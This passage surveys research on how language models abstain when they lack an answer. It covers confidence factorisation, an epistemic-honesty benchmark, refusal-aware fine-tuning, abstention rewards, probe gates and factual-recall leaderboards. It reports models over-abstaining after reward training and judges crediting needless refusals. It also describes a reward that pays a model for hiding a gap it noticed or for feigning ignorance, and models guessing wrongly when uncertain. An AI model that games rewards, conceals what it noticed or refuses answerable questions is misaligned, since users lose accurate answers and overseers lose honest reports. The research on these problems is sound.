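A single confidence number can't choose among the replies in the table. A model's confidence in its best guess combines several separate judgements:

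*P*(guess is right) = *P*(subject exists) × *P*(property applies) × *P*(a value exists) × *P*(guess matches it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented figures, three quite different questions can end up with the same confidence.

| Question | Subject exists | Property applies | Value exists | Guess matches | Confidence in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
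| The parish clerk's birthplace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Turing's spouse | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Wilson Brown's birthplace | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

A rule that abstains below 50% would decline all three. To explain why, the model needs the separate factors, as in the LM-KBC entry that checks whether a person is alive before looking for where they died. A known unknown would need another factor, the chance that anyone knows the answer.

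Even for the simpler choice between answering and declining, relying on a single number forces a trade-off. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) compared ways of measuring small, older models' confidence. On questions from the KUQ dataset, asking the models to state their confidence led to the right decision on 95.5% of answerable questions but only 15.9% of unanswerable ones. Using a cut-off on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words, led to the right decision on 61.4% of answerable questions and 78.2% of unanswerable ones.

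### A behavioural measure of epistemic honesty

Epistemic honesty means claiming no more than one has grounds for. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tried to measure it from replies alone, with 3,000 questions in four equal groups:

- questions about invented people, places, organisations, scientific concepts and works
- questions about events after the model's training data ended
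- obscure but true facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers had removed the answer

In the terms of the table above, the groups cover nonexistent entities, two kinds of unknown value, and information missing from the input. The measure has no questions about "no value", inapplicable properties, or known unknowns.

A program sorts each reply into one of four types: an abstention, a hedged answer, an unhedged correct answer or an unhedged wrong one. Three scores follow. Restraint is the share of abstentions and hedged answers. Avoidance of falsehood is one minus the share of unhedged wrong answers. Calibration compares stated confidence with accuracy, using only the unhedged answers. The composite is

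0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of falsehood + 0.25 × calibration

Suppose a model abstains or hedges on 60 of 100 questions, answers 10 correctly and gets 30 wrong. It scores 0.6 for restraint and 0.7 for avoidance of falsehood. If it states 90% confidence in all 40 answers but only 25% are right, the gap is 0.65 and its calibration score is 0.35. The composite weights these three scores by 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25, which gives about 0.58. Avoidance of falsehood has the largest weight because the researchers think an unhedged falsehood does the most harm, but a hospital or a law firm might choose different weights.

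Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models with search and extended reasoning turned off. Six of them show the range.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of falsehood | Calibration | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
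| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A model that abstains more often can still be less well calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini answers nearly everything, but its stated confidence is a fairly good guide to which answers to check. Claude 4.5 Haiku declines far more often, and its confidence is less reliable when it does answer.

An inability to read the documents doesn't explain a low score. When the researchers restored the missing answer to 259 of the documents, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 correctly. Across the matched pairs, models both abstained when the answer was missing and gave it when it was present in 95.8% of cases. On these questions, the models therefore abstained because the answer was missing rather than out of a general habit of declining.

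The other three groups have no such control. A model that declined every question about a person would get full marks on the questions about invented people, and the test would not show that it also declined questions about real people such as Marie Curie.

Models may not treat different kinds of absence alike. Across the 14 models, composite scores on invented things, recent events and obscure facts rose and fell together (correlations of 0.82 to 0.95). Scores on incomplete documents had almost no correlation with the other three (−0.21 to 0.02). Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented things and first on incomplete documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first and eleventh. This fits the finding that probes transfer poorly between missing passages and made-up names. But 14 models is a small sample, and their scores varied least on incomplete documents, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation.

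The rough order of the models is more reliable than their exact scores. Two people labelled 560 of the replies by hand, and they agreed closely with each other but only modestly with the program, which understated restraint by about 0.14. It understated restraint less for the Claude models, which gave them an advantage. With the human labels, the four Claude models still took the top four places on this sample, but in a different order.

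After each reply, the researchers also asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100, with instructions to report 0 if it had given no answer. Depending on the model, 6.9% to 79.6% of abstentions came with a 0. Some Claude models often gave figures such as 95% to 98%, which probably expressed confidence that declining was right. Because the same number can refer to an answer in one model and to the decision not to give one in another, Şenol and colleagues left abstentions out of the calibration score.

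### Labelled refusals and a token for "I don't know"

Early attempts to train models to abstain relied on labelled examples. R-Tuning, a refusal-aware method published in 2024, has a model answer a set of training questions and compares its answers with the correct ones. It then adds a statement of certainty to the examples the model got right and a statement of uncertainty to those it got wrong, and fine-tunes the model on the results. These labels have an advantage over a fixed list of unanswerable questions because they reflect the particular model's abilities. But a wrong answer is only a rough sign that the model lacks the information, and the label doesn't record why the model failed.

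Another 2024 method added a single token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary and continued training on ordinary text. The training target normally gives all the probability to the correct next token. When the model preferred a wrong token, this method moved part of that probability to the new token, and it moved more when the wrong preference was stronger. In the reported results, the model then expressed uncertainty in places where it had previously made mistakes, but it lost a small amount of stored knowledge.

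The new token is the closest thing in a language model to a database null. The softmax function has to distribute all of its probability among the tokens in the vocabulary, and the new token is an entry that carries no claim about the world. Like SQL's single null, it doesn't distinguish a value that is unknown from one that doesn't exist. The token appears wherever the model would probably be wrong, whether the clerk's birthplace is unknown or Turing had no spouse. One could add separate tokens for "unknown" and "none", much as Codd proposed two marks, but the training signal would then have to distinguish the two cases, and an ordinary text corpus doesn't provide that distinction.

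Most of the work that followed in 2025 and 2026 uses rewards to teach models when to decline, and lets them do so in ordinary sentences without changing their vocabulary.

### Rewards for abstaining

Many of these studies use a method called GRPO. It samples several replies to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

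Here *r*ᵢ is a reply's reward and *A*ᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages the reply. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If only correct answers earn a reward, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If wrong answers earn −1, abstentions 0 and correct answers 1, the average reward is −0.75, so "I don't know" has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. In a group with three correct answers and one "I don't know", the same reward scheme gives the abstention an advantage of −1.73, so the model learns to answer that question.

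*TruthRL* (2025) reports this pattern in practice. Right-or-wrong rewards quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, while three-level rewards preserved it. Abstention became more common in groups without a correct answer and less common in groups with one.

The three-level reward can also make models abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes models that abstained more and more early in training and never recovered. Most of the groups of samples that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so comparing rewards within a group nearly always favoured abstaining. Once every sample for a question is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and the model can't learn from comparing them, which would explain why the models never recovered.

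One remedy is to set the reward separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search the web, first estimates the probability *p* that the model will answer a given question correctly. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention

(1 − *p*) − *c*

where *c* is a correction that changes during training if the model declines too much or too little. Leaving *c* aside, a question with *p* = 0.2 gives an expected 0.2 for answering and 0.8 for declining. At *p* = 0.7 the figures are 0.7 and 0.3, so the balance tips at one half. This addresses the failure that Bottman and Oblomkov found, in which a model learned to decline according to its average accuracy instead of its chances on each question. The estimate of *p* comes from before this stage of training, though, so it may become outdated as the model improves.

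A simpler scheme gives full marks for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3 8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A model could get full marks by never answering, but the paper argues that this doesn't happen because keeping confident correct answers requires the smallest change in behaviour.

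### Stopping when something is missing

Reasoning models also often keep reasoning after they identify missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares them with people. In an online experiment with usable data from 83 participants, people recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept writing.

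The researchers therefore rewarded models for stopping. Let *n* be the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* the first sentence that mentions missing information. The wasted share is *e* = (*n* − *k*)/*n*, and the reward is

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5*e*

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If a model mentions the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more and then correctly abstains, *e* is 0.75 and it earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, it earns about 0.92.

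As a side effect, the formula gives a model that is going to guess anyway some incentive not to mention the gap. If the model mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and then guesses wrongly, it earns 0.125. If it guesses wrongly without ever mentioning a gap, it earns 0.5, because *e* is then zero.

About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Across three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, correct abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (14.7% according to the abstract), and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, a loss that includes both needless refusals and ordinary mistakes.

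In the control conditions, rewarding only correct answers and correct abstentions also improved abstention in all four models, but it lowered accuracy by 2 points and hardly shortened the reasoning. Adding a plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. So the improvement in abstention seems to come mainly from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding the right response to them, as in Song and colleagues' experiment. The efficiency term mostly reduces computation.

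With all of these methods, how often a model refuses needlessly still depends on tuning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* describes the size of the abstention reward as a direct control over the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. It adds that first training models on examples of abstention can help them decline more of the questions they should, if developers apply this training carefully.

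### Using a probe as a gate

If a model's hidden states indicate that a question is unanswerable, one could skip the training and let a probe decide when to intervene. Kamiński and colleagues built such a gate for four open models. It converts the probe's score *s* into a probability,

*P*(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*)))

with *a* and *b* fitted on separate examples. If the result is above 0.5, the gate blocks the answer. For single questions it prints a fixed refusal, and in a conversation it has the model ask for the most important missing detail. To test whether the signal carries over, the researchers used probes that had never seen the dataset in question.

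In the conversations, a second model played the user. It picked whichever undisclosed detail answered the question, and the reply quoted it word for word. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions: plain model | 37.8 | 37.8 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| Single questions: prompt to abstain | 63.6 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
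| Single questions: probe gate | 58.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 51.5 |
| Conversations: plain model | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Conversations: prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Conversations: recap before answering | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Conversations: probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Conversations: gate with the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |

On single questions, the gate was much better than the plain model, but a one-line instruction to abstain did better still in all four. The gate's weakness was mainly its cut-off. In Qwen and Granite, it blocked 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD questions, answerable or not. Yet the probe ranked answerable and unanswerable questions better than chance within nearly every dataset. Lavi and colleagues had the same problem when they moved a direction from one dataset to another.

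In conversations, the gate significantly improved Granite and Gemma, made Qwen worse and left Ministral about the same. A recap, which repeats all the user's messages to the model before its final answer, scored higher in every model, though the lead was clear only for Qwen and Granite.

Better detection wouldn't change this much. When the gate fired, the user had left something out 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that fired at random. Replacing the probe with the true labels added at most 8 points. The larger problem is that models make poor use of the clarification they receive. Persistence may help, since a gate that kept triggering questions until the user had nothing left to add outperformed every other gate in every model. That method isn't practical, because it requires knowing in advance how much the user will say.

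### The strongest models in late 2026

Most of the training experiments above used models with no more than 8 billion parameters. For leading commercial systems, the best current evidence comes from a test of factual recall by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Its net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't correct:

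hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

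Models with similar net scores can behave very differently. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 10%, so when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so 11% of the time. Together with its net score, that rate implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or partly answered more than a third. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

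Newer models don't always abstain more. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%, although its net score improved by 7 points. Anthropic describes a similar shift in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score. These changes seem to reflect choices about how readily to answer when uncertain as much as differences in ability. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score.

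Every question in this test has a correct answer, so the figures measure how models handle unknown values, not whether the same models would say that Turing never married.

### Can a model learn to name the reason?

Most methods for improving abstention aim at a single reply. Liu and colleagues used no training, but added a reminder while a model was reasoning that told it to stop and output "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on "undefined operations, missing values, or unspecified conditions". The right reply to an undefined operation such as 84 ÷ 0 is "there is no answer", while the right reply to a missing value is a question. In their training experiment, Song and colleagues likewise rewarded only "I don't know" on unanswerable problems, even those whose conditions contradict each other. A model that pointed out the contradiction instead would have lost the reward. Du and Hu found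 that when models without such training pointed out that a problem was flawed, they usually said why, so this kind of training could make them less informative.

Grading has the same problem. Kirichenko and colleagues' instructions for the judging model, which the study of efficient reasoning lightly adapted, describe a fitting reply for each kind of question. For example, a model asked "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" can reply that leopards don't have wings. But the judge returns only yes or no, so a reply that apologizes and refuses to help scores just as well.

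A few methods address more than whether a model abstains. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores whether a reply detected the missing conditions separately from whether it abstained. Abstain-R1 goes further and rewards the model for identifying those conditions. Both address incomplete questions, so they teach a model to say what is missing from the input. A 2024 paper whose title begins "Don't just say 'I don't know'!" is broader. It fine-tunes a model on examples it generated itself, teaching it to decline four types of question that have no definite answer and to explain why they have none.

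So models can learn to give reasons, at least for some kinds of unanswerable question. But none of these methods uses identically worded questions about similarly famous people to train models to distinguish "he never married" from "I don't know whom he married", or to test whether they can.

A reward for that contrast would need to treat a wrong reason as an error, since telling a user that a married clerk never married is as false as naming the wrong wife. Suppose the correct reason earns 1, a wrong reason −1 and a plain "I don't know" 0.3. A model that is right about the reason with probability *q* should state it only if

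*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0.3

which means *q* above 0.65. Below that, "I don't know" is worth more. The plain reply should earn nothing, however, when the model has already shown that it has the fact, for example by repeatedly and correctly describing the person as unmarried. Otherwise the reward would still pay a model for claiming ignorance it doesn't have.
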